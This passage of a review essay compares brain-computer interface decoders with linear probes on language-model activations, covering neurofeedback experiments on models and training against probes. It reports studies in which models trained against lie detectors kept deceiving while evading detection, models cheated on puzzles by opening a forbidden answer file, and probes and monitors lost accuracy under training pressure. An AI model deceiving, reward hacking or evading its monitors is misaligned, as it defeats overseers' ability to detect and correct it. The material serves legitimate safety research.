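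The group with natural control was faster at a simple grasping task on the first day. The gap narrowed with practice but had not closed by the fourth day. The researchers found no difference in a harder task, moving fragile "eggs" without breaking them, or in switching between grips. The people trained on unrelated gestures later did better when everyone learned a new set of gestures.

Natural control gave people a head start, but most of their final skill came from practice. The experiment does not quite match a decoder that is wrong about content, because the software recognised the gestures equally well in both groups (89% and 88% correct after calibration) and only the link between the gesture and the bionic hand was arbitrary. In a similar test with neurons, the arbitrary decoder would also have to fit the intrinsic manifold as well as the natural one does, or it might do worse for that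 reason alone.

### Stimulating the neurons

The tests so far rely on correlations between firing and something else. Stimulating or silencing neurons can test whether the rest of the brain uses their activity. In a BCI, the experimenter has to look for an effect on the assumed variable somewhere other than the cursor, for example in the subject's own movements, choices or reports. The cursor will move when the decoded neurons fire and stop when they fall silent, whatever they represent.

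Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, did such an experiment with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and earned sugar water by stopping in a reward zone and licking. The researchers identified cells that fired in the reward zone, then used light to activate them while the mouse was still in the middle of the track. On average, about 14 of the targeted cells responded.

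Activating reward-zone cells made the mice lick more, as if they had already reached the reward zone. Activating cells that normally fire near the start of the track did not increase licking, and neither did activating a larger number of neurons that were not place cells. Licking increased more when more reward-zone cells responded.

If the cells encode location, activating them should make the mouse act as though it were somewhere else. Activating the reward-zone cells would have produced much the same result if those cells encoded an expectation of reward or an urge to lick. To help separate these explanations, the researchers also activated cells from the start of the track. Mice then ran past the reward zone more often than when reward-zone cells were activated, as one would expect if the mice thought they had further to go. The light probably also activated some neurons outside the imaged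 plane, so the researchers can't be sure that the targeted cells caused the whole effect.

The same approach would be harder in motor cortex, because activating neurons there could move the hand in some direction whether they drive muscles or specify the direction. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could repeat the stimulation with the arm in different postures. If the neurons specify a direction in space, the hand should move the same way each time. If they drive particular muscles, the direction of movement should turn with the arm.

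A paralysed person can instead report what the stimulation feels like. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) notes that electrical stimulation of frontal and parietal areas has made people report an "urge to move". Such an urge is a change in intention itself, but it does not show that a particular group of recorded neurons carries the intended *velocity*. Showing that would require stimulation of neurons with different preferred directions to produce urges to move in different directions.

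### Silencing them

If the brain uses a group of neurons to represent a variable, silencing them should disturb behaviour that depends on that variable. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced the lateral intraparietal area on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Neurons in this area reflect the evidence a monkey is gathering for a choice between two targets. Two monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered with an eye movement.

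At first, the monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often. In sessions with a clear bias, they were right on about 60% of trials when that target was correct and 80 to 100% when the other one was. Their eye movements were otherwise normal, so the problem was in the decision. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by 500, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received a silencing drug, it also weakened from session to session.

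Other parts of the brain had presumably taken over. An experimenter who averaged over a long session, or looked only at the end of it, could have concluded that the area played no part in the decision. Two earlier studies had found small effects or none, and Jeurissen and colleagues suspect this was partly because those experiments silenced less tissue. The lack of an effect therefore doesn't show that the silenced neurons have no role. Silencing one area can also disrupt others that depend on it, so an effect doesn't prove that the silenced neurons have a role.

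The method of silencing also matters. *Methods matter* (2018) reviews cases in which temporary and permanent damage to the same area gave different results. For instance, animals soon recover from permanent damage to either of two areas that control eye movements, and the problem lasts only if both are damaged. Like performance with a new decoder, the effect of silencing is most informative before the brain has had time to adapt.

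### Robotic arms that help

Many newer BCIs include software that helps the user finish the task. In *shared control*, the device combines the user's commands with its own. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, built a robotic arm with a camera that recognised objects on a table. Once the user had brought the hand within about 25 centimetres of an object, the computer began to guide it into position:

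$$\mathbf{C} = (1-\alpha)\mathbf{R} + \alpha\mathbf{B}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-11.6D + 6.9}}$$

Here $\mathbf{B}$ is the velocity decoded from the brain, $\mathbf{R}$ is the velocity the robot's software computes, and $\mathbf{C}$ is the hand's resulting velocity. $D$ is the distance left to the best grasping position, scaled from 1 at the edge of the zone to 0 at the object. The user's share, $\alpha$, is 99% at the edge, 25% halfway in and 0.1% at the object. The user still had to command the hand to close.

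Two people with tetraplegia used the arm to pick up cubes and place them on a box. The first, who had electrodes in motor cortex, succeeded on 78% of trials with the software and 22% without it. The second, who had electrodes in somatosensory and parietal cortex instead, succeeded on 46% with it and none without it.

The user's brain activity still affected the outcome. When the second participant had to lift a particular one of two cubes, and the software had no information about which, he lifted the correct one on 92% of trials with assistance and 46% without. With assistance, he lifted the wrong cube only once in 24 trials. But the software took over once he brought the hand close enough to the correct cube, and a rough left-or-right signal can be enough to do that. His success is evidence that the activity differed with his goal, but it does not show that the activity contained information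 about the hand's velocity throughout the reach.

A 2025 system from the University of California, Los Angeles, combined signals from a cap of scalp electrodes with an artificial intelligence "copilot" that used a camera view of the scene to infer what the user was trying to do. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three people without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down tried to hit eight targets with a cursor and move four blocks with a robotic arm. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) reports that the copilot also improved his cursor control fourfold.

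Software assistance can make success weaker evidence that a decoder is right, because it also helps users succeed with wrong decoders. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that unaided users succeed with 80% of right decoders and 40% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If assistance raises these figures to 95% and 85%, the ratio falls to 1.12. To find out how much the software does alone, an experimenter could replace the decoded commands with random ones, or with commands recorded during a different trial, and see how often the arm still completes the task.

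### Language models that correct speech

Speech interfaces get similar help from a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is in ordinary English. A decoder first turns brain activity into probabilities for phonemes, the sounds that make up words. The system then looks for the words that best fit both the activity and the language:

$$P(\text{words} \mid \text{activity}) \propto P(\text{activity} \mid \text{words}) \times P(\text{words})$$

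Suppose someone tries to say "a glass of water", and the brain activity fits "wader" better than "water" by 3 to 2. If the language model gives "water" a thousand times the probability of "wader" after "a glass of", the combined odds favor "water" by about 670 to 1, and the system prints it. The sentence is right even though the brain activity alone favored the wrong word.

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) gives error rates for both stages. The participant, T12, attempted to speak aloud at an average of 62 words per minute. The researchers later reran the large-vocabulary data with a better language model.

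| Vocabulary and language model | Phonemes wrong | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 words, original model | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| 125,000 words, better model | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| 50 words | 21.4% | 9.1% |

The better language model removed about a quarter of the word errors without changing what the system read from the brain. Word error was even lower with a 50-word vocabulary, although the system was no better at identifying phonemes. Phoneme errors are therefore more informative about the neurons than word errors are. This also applies to the first-session result, where the 0.44% word error came from a 50-word vocabulary.

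In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (2022), a participant spelled sentences by silently attempting to say a code word for each letter. Without a vocabulary constraint or language model, the system's median error rates were 35.1% for characters and 100% for words. The word error rate overstates the decoder's errors because this version did not insert spaces between words. Requiring the letters to form words from a fixed vocabulary significantly reduced both error rates, even without a language model.

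### When control is enough

A person can use a speech interface to talk to their family without knowing what information their neurons carry. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who used one nearly every day without researchers present. The interface had a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words, used a language model to correct its output, and recalibrated itself in the background as his brain activity drifted. He could also use it to move a cursor and fix mistakes in the text. He mainly needs the words on the screen to be the ones he meant, and he rated that himself after each sentence.

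By this standard, a failed content test need not count against a device. The man who spelled with two tones had no detectable signal for attempted movement, and the second user of the robotic arm had no electrodes in motor cortex, but both could do things with a BCI that they couldn't do without one. People have good reason to use a device that practice, a copilot or a language model has made useful, but that usefulness is not evidence for the assumption behind the device's design.

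A failed test can still reveal practical problems. Mender and colleagues were interested in systems that stimulate a paralysed person's own muscles. These systems have to produce different forces for similar movements. A muscle decoder calibrated with an empty hand might provide too little force to lift a full cup. The user may learn to compensate by trying harder, but the designer should find the problem before the user tries to lift a hot drink.

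## Language models given scores from their own activations

Language models are good subjects for studying how a system controls a readout of its own activity, because researchers can read every number inside them exactly and rerun an experiment from the same starting point as often as they like. Neither is possible with a brain. Since 2025, several groups have given models scores computed from their internal activity and asked them to raise or lower those scores. Some models could do this, but mostly through their choice of words.

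### Activations and linear probes

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and predicts which token comes next. For each token it computes a long list of numbers called *activations* (2,880 of them in the open model GPT-OSS-20B). The list passes through the model's layers, and each layer adds something to it:

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{h}_i^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{a}_i^{(l)} + \mathbf{m}_i^{(l)}$$

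Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $\mathbf{a}_i^{(l)}$ comes from a step called attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $\mathbf{m}_i^{(l)}$ comes from a small network that works on token $i$ alone. Because of attention, a token's activations depend on everything before it, so the same sentence can have quite different activations at two points in a conversation.

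A *linear probe* reads a property from these numbers with a weighted sum. If $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average of the activations over the tokens of a text, at one chosen layer, the probe computes

$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $p$ the estimated probability that the text has the property. The classifier that set the size of the disc in Cortese and colleagues' experiment had the same form, with voxels in place of activations. Suppose a probe for positive sentiment used just two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and $b = 0$. Activations of 1 and 0.5 then give $s = 1.5$ and $p = 0.82$, as do activations of 0.5 and −0.5.

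To find the weights, researchers run the model on texts they have labelled, record the activations, and choose the weights that best predict the labels. This leaves the model unchanged. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, uses probes to detect sabotage and adjusts only the probes' parameters. Probes need little extra compute to run, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has used its findings to deploy such probes on its Gemini models.

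The labels used to train a probe carry an assumption about what it detects, much as calibration does for a BCI. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a probe for deception. The researchers instruct the model to be honest or dishonest, then insert the same factual statement as its reply either way. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the statement. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't simply pick up whether the statement is true. The probe may then detect an intention to deceive, or only that the instruction mentioned dishonesty. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Ritchie and colleagues gave much the same warning about brain imaging.

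### Learning from labelled sentences

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback to language models by putting all the feedback into a conversation. The model saw up to 256 example sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, each followed by a label of 0 or 1. The instructions described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence". To compute it, the researchers chose a direction $\mathbf{w}$ in the space of activations and checked on which side of a threshold the sentence fell:

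$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $\theta$ at the median, so about half the sentences received each label. The model's weights never changed, so it could learn only from the text in its context.

Some of the directions came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. Others were *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary, ranked from most to least variation. Most of these had no clear meaning.

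| Task | What happens after the examples | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The model predicts the label of a new sentence | Accuracy |
| Explicit control | The model writes a sentence to match a given label | Activations on the sentence it wrote |
| Implicit control | The model gets a label to match, but the researchers supply the sentence | Activations on the supplied sentence |

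In the control tasks, the researchers compared the model's activations when it was aiming for label 1 with those when it was aiming for label 0. They calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. They swapped the labels in half of the conversations so that a reaction to the digits themselves could not explain the result.

The models succeeded to some degree at all three tasks. Explicit control improved with more examples. It was strongest for the morality direction, and stronger for early principal components than for late ones. Implicit control showed a similar pattern but was much weaker. Both kinds of control were generally stronger in larger models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and in deeper layers. When the largest model wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations beyond the values that ordinary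 sentences produced.

Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their internal activity, and compared this part to the intrinsic manifold in monkeys. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, prompts aimed at a principal component moved it more than they moved the others on average for the components tested up to the 32nd, but not for the 128th or 512th. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because the manifold limits which firing patterns a monkey can readily produce, whereas a late principal component may be hard to control only because the example sentences don't reveal what it responds to.

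### Privileged access

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could succeed at explicit control without any access to its activations. Suppose the examples with label 1 are about helping people and those with label 0 are about cheating. A model asked to match label 1 can continue the pattern with another sentence about helping, which a person could do equally well from the transcript alone. The words themselves will then produce the right activations.

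Such a person lacks *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that outside observers don't have. You can feel that you are hungry, but other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. Aoki and colleagues set two conditions for privileged access in a language model: someone who sees only the model's input and output cannot reliably work out the quantity in question, and the model can, because its internal states encode it.

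They took this standard from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models can accurately report their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. Four models wrote a sentence and then reported whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, they nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a "factual" one. The models were no more accurate about their own temperature than about that of other models.

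*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a less strict, "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. A model's report counts as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it, even if the model worked out the answer by rereading its own text. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help answer the question here, which is whether a model did anything beyond choosing its words.

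Evidence that models have privileged access is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In a study by Binder and colleagues, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

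Aoki and colleagues applied their objection to implicit control as well. A model asked to match label 1 might prepare to write a moral sentence, and its activations might still carry traces of that plan while it processes the sentence the researchers supply instead. In that case, the model would know nothing about the probe's direction, but the effect would still be real, because the activations would have changed while the words stayed the same, and anyone relying on the probe would get a different reading.

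### One sentence, fifty times

To rule out both explanations, Aoki and colleagues removed the examples and the model's choice of words. They told the model to maximise a score while replying with exactly the same sentence on each of 50 turns. As in human decoded neurofeedback, the model saw a number but was not told what it measured. They tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using about 250 sentences from each of three datasets. They placed probes for positive sentiment, moral acceptability and truth at five depths in each model.

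The score was computed in three ways. The rewarded score was $100p$, rounded down, where $p$ is the sentiment probe's output. The reversed score was 100 minus that number, and the random score was unrelated to the activations. If $p = 0.82$, the model receives 82 as the rewarded score or 18 as the reversed score. To raise its score, a model that could control its activations would make them more positive with the rewarded score and less positive with the reversed one.

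The results were weak and inconsistent. On the sentiment dataset, activations at the middle layer became more positive over the 50 turns under all three kinds of score. The researchers then compared the rewarded and reversed conditions at the final turn in 120 tests. Half of the tests used the probe, and half used the model's own answer when asked to classify the sentence. The difference was significant in the predicted direction in 45 tests, including 24 of the 40 on sentiment but only 8 of the 40 on truth, and 19 of the 30 on one model but only 6 of the 30 on another. Every effect was smaller than $d = 0.5$. In at least a dozen of the 60 probe tests, the activations moved clearly in the wrong direction, with one-sided p-values above 0.975. Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations did not improve the results, with 38 tests significant.

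Even the successes may not show that the models controlled their activations. The sentiment activations drifted upwards in every condition, so the rewarded scores tended to rise during a session and the reversed scores tended to fall. If seeing high numbers makes a model's activations more positive regardless of its instructions, that effect alone would separate the two conditions. A better test would be to give the model the same kind of score with opposite instructions.

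Other experiments suggest that a model can change its activations even when the sentence is fixed. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, told 25 models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread. The task came from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). In 20 of the 25, the instruction strengthened the concept in the activations by more than five standard deviations, measured at the layer where the effect was largest. These models were told what to think about and didn't have to discover it from a score, so the difficulty in neurofeedback may be finding out what to change.

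### Separating the writer from the subject

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a model has an advantage in controlling its own activations. A *writer* model produced the sentences, and a *subject* model processed them. The score came from the subject's activations. The writer and the subject could be the same model or different ones.

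This design, together with a fixed-sentence version, separates three explanations for a score that moves as instructed.

| Explanation | When an outside model writes | When the sentence is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The writer learns from the scores which sentences do well | An equally skilled outsider does just as well | No effect |
| The subject uses access to its activations to choose sentences | An equally skilled outsider does worse | No effect |
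| The subject changes how it processes a sentence | The score still moves | The score still moves |

The researchers used 42 readouts, most of them hard to guess from the text, because any writer can guess how to raise a sentiment score. Six were ordinary probes for sentiment, morality or truthfulness. Twelve were random directions among the lower-ranked principal components, and another twelve captured parts of the activations that a separate model could not reconstruct from the words. The last twelve measured how sharply the activations changed direction from one token to the next. They scaled each readout so that its median over a set of reference sentences was 50 and the middle 98% of sentences spanned 100 points.

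In the free-writing experiment, each of five models wrote sentences for all five, including itself. A session began with a set sentence and lasted 20 turns, and the model was told to aim for either a high or a low score. One session went from a sentence about unpaid subcontractors (which scored 61) to one about an ancient library (78), and then to one about a mysterious artefact (21).

Readouts can drift just because the conversation gets longer, so for every real session the researchers also ran a control session with random scores and subtracted its result. They ran 168,000 sessions in all.

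By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts by an average of 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models stayed within a point of zero. Taken alone, 24 points looks like impressive self-control. But the same two models moved other models' readouts by similar amounts. To make the comparison fair, the researchers described the effect of writer $W$ on subject $S$ as a sum:

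$$\text{effect}(W \to S) \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

Here $m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ is the writer's skill and $b_S$ is how easily the subject's readouts move. They estimated all three only from pairs of different models, then predicted how well each model should do when writing for itself. For example, if $m$ were 5, $a_W$ were 9 and $b_S$ were 4, the prediction would be 18 points. A model that scored 25 would have a 7-point advantage, which might come from access to its own activations. None of the five models had an advantage significantly above zero, but only two were skilled writers, so the test could have missed a small advantage.

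The effects nearly vanished when the sentence was fixed for 30 turns. The researchers tested ten models on 40 sentences and measured the gap between sessions with instructions to raise the score and those with instructions to lower it, again after subtracting the random-score controls. A model's general reaction to seeing high or low scores cancels out in this gap, which avoids the ambiguity in Aoki and colleagues' comparison. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

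These gaps combine movement in both directions, so they should be halved before comparing them with the free-writing results. Gemma moved its readouts by 24 points when it could choose the words and by about 0.2 when it could not. Still, the three positive effects were statistically clear, and those in the two Qwen models appeared within the first few turns and persisted. Better sentence choice can't explain these effects, because the models could not choose the sentences. Baldelli and colleagues caution, however, that random scores might affect a model differently depending on whether it has been told to raise or lower them.

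In a further fixed-sentence experiment with eight models and six monitors, including one for deception, no model learned to lower a monitor's score.

### Choosing text and re-aiming

None of these papers compares its results with re-aiming in animals, but the two have much in common. A monkey that re-aims intends a different movement, and its neurons fire as they normally would for that movement. Likewise, a model that writes a different sentence gets the activations that normally go with that sentence. Neither needs to know which neurons or activations determine the score, or to produce an unfamiliar pattern of activity.

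The main difference is that another model can write a language model's sentence for it, while nobody else can form the monkey's private intention. In this respect, free writing is more like choosing which pictures to show a person in a brain scanner, because the pictures change the person's brain activity and it makes little difference who picks them. Researchers who suspect a monkey of re-aiming have to look for the substitute movement in neurons outside the decoder. With a language model, they can read the transcript and have another writer produce the text.

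The effects in the fixed-sentence experiments are closer to re-aiming in the strict sense. Aoki and colleagues suggested that a model prepares one sentence while the researchers supply another. If so, it is using a familiar internal state in place of the one the supplied words would normally produce. Something similar may explain the small effects in the Qwen models, but nobody has traced how the scores in the conversation change the activations.

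If a model raises a morality score by writing about kindness, the probe isn't wrong, because the sentence is about kindness. By contrast, when the woman moved a cursor up by attempting to move her wrist down, the decoder mislabelled her intention. A change in a model's score is more worrying when the text stays the same.

The free-writing results show that a model's ability to control a readout is little evidence of what the readout measures. Most of the 42 readouts had no obvious meaning, and some were random directions, yet Gemma could change their values through its choice of words. Someone who had named one of those random directions "caution" could have cited Gemma's success as evidence that the name was right. Ganguly and Carmena's monkey likewise controlled a cursor through a decoder whose weights researchers had shuffled among the monkey's neurons.

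The negative results may not hold for larger models or for models with more practice. Baldelli and colleagues used open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, and Aoki and colleagues went up to 70 billion. Extrapolating to larger models is hard because the evidence on size is mixed. Ji-An and colleagues found that control tended to increase with size, but Kowalski and colleagues found no such trend when they told models with up to 744 billion parameters what to think about. The models also had little practice. They received 30 to 50 scores per session in the fixed-sentence neurofeedback experiments, while the monkeys in the 2014 study had hundreds of trials with each new decoder.

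Most importantly, the models' weights stayed the same throughout. Anything a model learned came from the conversation and was lost when the conversation ended. Ji-An and colleagues note that animals usually learn to control single neurons over hours or days, which gives their synapses time to change. The closest equivalent in a language model is training, which changes the weights.

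## What happens to a probe when a model is trained against it

Engineers who want a model to stop lying or insulting people could use a probe's score in training to penalise the model whenever the probe detects the behaviour. This creates *training pressure*, a push to change whatever the score depends on, which can include the link between the score and the behaviour.

### A fixed readout on a changing system

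When a monkey learns an arbitrary decoder, the decoder's weights $W$ stay fixed and the monkey's firing $\mathbf{r}$ changes until the output $W\mathbf{r}$ earns a reward. When engineers train a model against a frozen probe, the probe's weights $\mathbf{w}$ stay fixed and the model's activations $\mathbf{h}$ change until the score is low. In the simplest version, training adjusts the model's own weights $\theta$ to reduce

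$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,p(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the model's error on its ordinary task, $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the unwanted behaviour, computed from its score $s$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Training can make $p$ small by removing the behaviour, which leaves the probe nothing to detect. It can also keep the behaviour but change the accompanying activations, so that the score no longer tracks the behaviour. A made-up example with two-number activations shows why we can't distinguish these outcomes from the score. Suppose abusive replies give activations of $(2, 0)$, polite replies give $(0, 0)$, and the probe computes $s = h_1 - 1$.

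| Model | Reply to an insulting comment | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Abusive | 2, 0 | 1 |
| After training, behaviour gone | Polite | 0, 0 | −1 |
| After training, score no longer tracks it | Abusive | 0, 2 | −1 |

The probe ignores the second number, so both trained models satisfy the penalty equally well. The 2,880 activations that a probe reads in GPT-OSS-20B can change in 2,879 independent directions without affecting its score. Cursor decoders also ignore some directions of neural activity, and most of the memory trace that Losey and colleagues found in monkeys lay in those directions.

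An engineer needs evidence other than the score to tell the two trained models apart. They could read the replies, or label some from the trained model and fit a new probe. For the model in the last row, a probe that reads $h_2$ would separate abusive from polite replies perfectly.

Training can also push all the scores down together. If abusive replies now scored −0.5 and polite ones −2.5, a monitor with its threshold at zero would flag nothing until someone lowered the threshold. Researchers usually report the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In this example the AUC would be 1, because the probe would still rank every abusive reply above every polite one.

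### Training a model to be less toxic

Wehner and Fritz (2025) measured how much accuracy probes lose when they are used to train a model, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small open model with no prior training to make it polite, respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate classifier, which read only the text, labelled each reply as toxic or not. Wehner and Fritz then fitted probes to the model's average activations at one layer, using 500 examples for each probe. Ten probes fitted to different examples all detected toxicity, but their weight vectors pointed about 76 degrees apart on average.

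They tried two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned to predict the text of 10,000 toxic comments, with the probe's output added as a penalty, as in the formula for $L$. In preference training, the original model generated five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and they selected the replies with the lowest and highest probe scores. Training then made the low-scoring reply more likely and the high-scoring one less likely.

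For both kinds, Wehner and Fritz compared a single probe with an ensemble of ten. They also kept two probes out of training and fitted two new ones afterwards. Before training, 22 to 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier picks replies | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
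| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training with probes cut toxicity by more than a third and left the probes accurate. Wehner and Fritz suggest that this training encourages the model to preserve the features that distinguish good replies from bad ones. A simpler explanation is that the training put pressure only on the model's choice of words. The probe scored only replies the model had written before training, so no later change in the activations could have improved a score.

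This doesn't explain why probes did worse after training with the text classifier, but that result may be noise. The researchers ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. The new probe also did worse than the old one (0.770 against 0.866), when it should do at least as well, perhaps because the less toxic model produced too few toxic replies to learn from.

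The supervised penalty could act on the activations directly. With one probe, the AUC of the probe used in training was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, and retrained probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training mostly lowered the scores without changing their ranking. But the penalty also barely changed the behaviour, reducing toxic replies from 38% to 35%, so this is weak evidence about how stronger pressure would affect a probe. The ensemble helped after preference training but not after supervised training, and the researchers concluded that ensembles are largely unnecessary when engineers can retrain the probes.

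### Training with a lie detector

Lies are harder to spot in text than toxicity, so a lie detector could save a company a lot of expensive checking. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes models honest. They built a data set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive reply denies it.

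The detector was a probe fitted to 5% of the data. To imitate human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless the detector warns them, the researchers assigned a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. If the detector catches a fraction $q$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q$$

Lying earns less reward on average than telling the truth whenever $q$, the share of lies the detector catches, is above one third. In practice, the detector had to catch far more than that. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several replies and learns from their rewards, gave deceptive replies more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. Their lies can't have been a random sample, or the detector would have made lying earn less than telling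 the truth.

GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies. A weaker detector could also be enough if the researchers held the model close to a reference model. They did this by subtracting a penalty from the reward $R$:

$$J = R - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. This depends on having an honest reference model, since the penalty would hold a model just as close to a deceptive one.

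The type of training also mattered. When the model learned from a fixed set of reply pairs, without trying out replies of its own, fewer than 25% of its replies were deceptive with realistic detectors. Model size made no clear difference between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations, not on those of the model in training. A trained model could therefore change its score only through its wording, as in the free-writing neurofeedback experiments. The experiments didn't test whether training would also have changed how the model represents a lie. They did show that a detector can still be somewhat useful after it has failed at its original threshold. In one model that lied in 93% of its replies, many lies scored below the threshold but well above honest replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false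 alarms.

### Rewards and gradients

A probe's score can enter training as a reward or as part of the formula that training differentiates. In the second case, training calculates how the penalty changes with each activation:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \mathbf{h}} = p(1-p)\,\mathbf{w}$$

The right side of the gradient equation contains only the probe's weights and output, so a small step against this gradient lowers the score whether or not the behaviour changes. When the score is used only as a reward, training makes high-scoring replies less likely without using the probe's weights, although the activations may still shift as the model changes.

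In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a model arithmetic puzzles and let it cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the answer. With ordinary training, cheating rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Every version of training that used a probe's score nearly eliminated cheating, and the models solved 96 to 98% of puzzles honestly. In another experiment, the researchers trained two models to avoid harmful answers.

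| Experiment and measure | Original probe before training | Original probe, score used only as a reward | Original probe, gradients through the score | New linear probe after training with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe remained useful when its score was used only as a reward, but performed close to chance when gradients passed through it. In both cases, a new probe could still find the information. Fel and colleagues ran the cheating experiment three times per method but the harmfulness experiment only once per setting. However, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) and earlier studies found that training can teach a model to evade a probe or a monitor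 that reads its reasoning, sometimes even when the score is used only as a reward.

An accurate probe doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. When Fel and colleagues trained for longer with the harmfulness reward, the models' answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harm but were useless.

The researchers call a probe's failure under training "circumvention". They avoid the more common word "obfuscation" because it suggests an intention to hide, which the training procedure doesn't require. They distinguish five levels of monitoring: the original probe, a new linear probe at the same layer, a nonlinear probe at that layer, a probe at a different layer, and a separate model that reads the text. These levels matter because one kind of probe can fail while the information is still there. In an image classifier, the researchers removed the difference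 in average activations between pictures with land backgrounds and pictures with water backgrounds. A new linear probe then scored 0.59, little better than chance, while a nonlinear one scored above 0.98.

### Probes that age without any pressure

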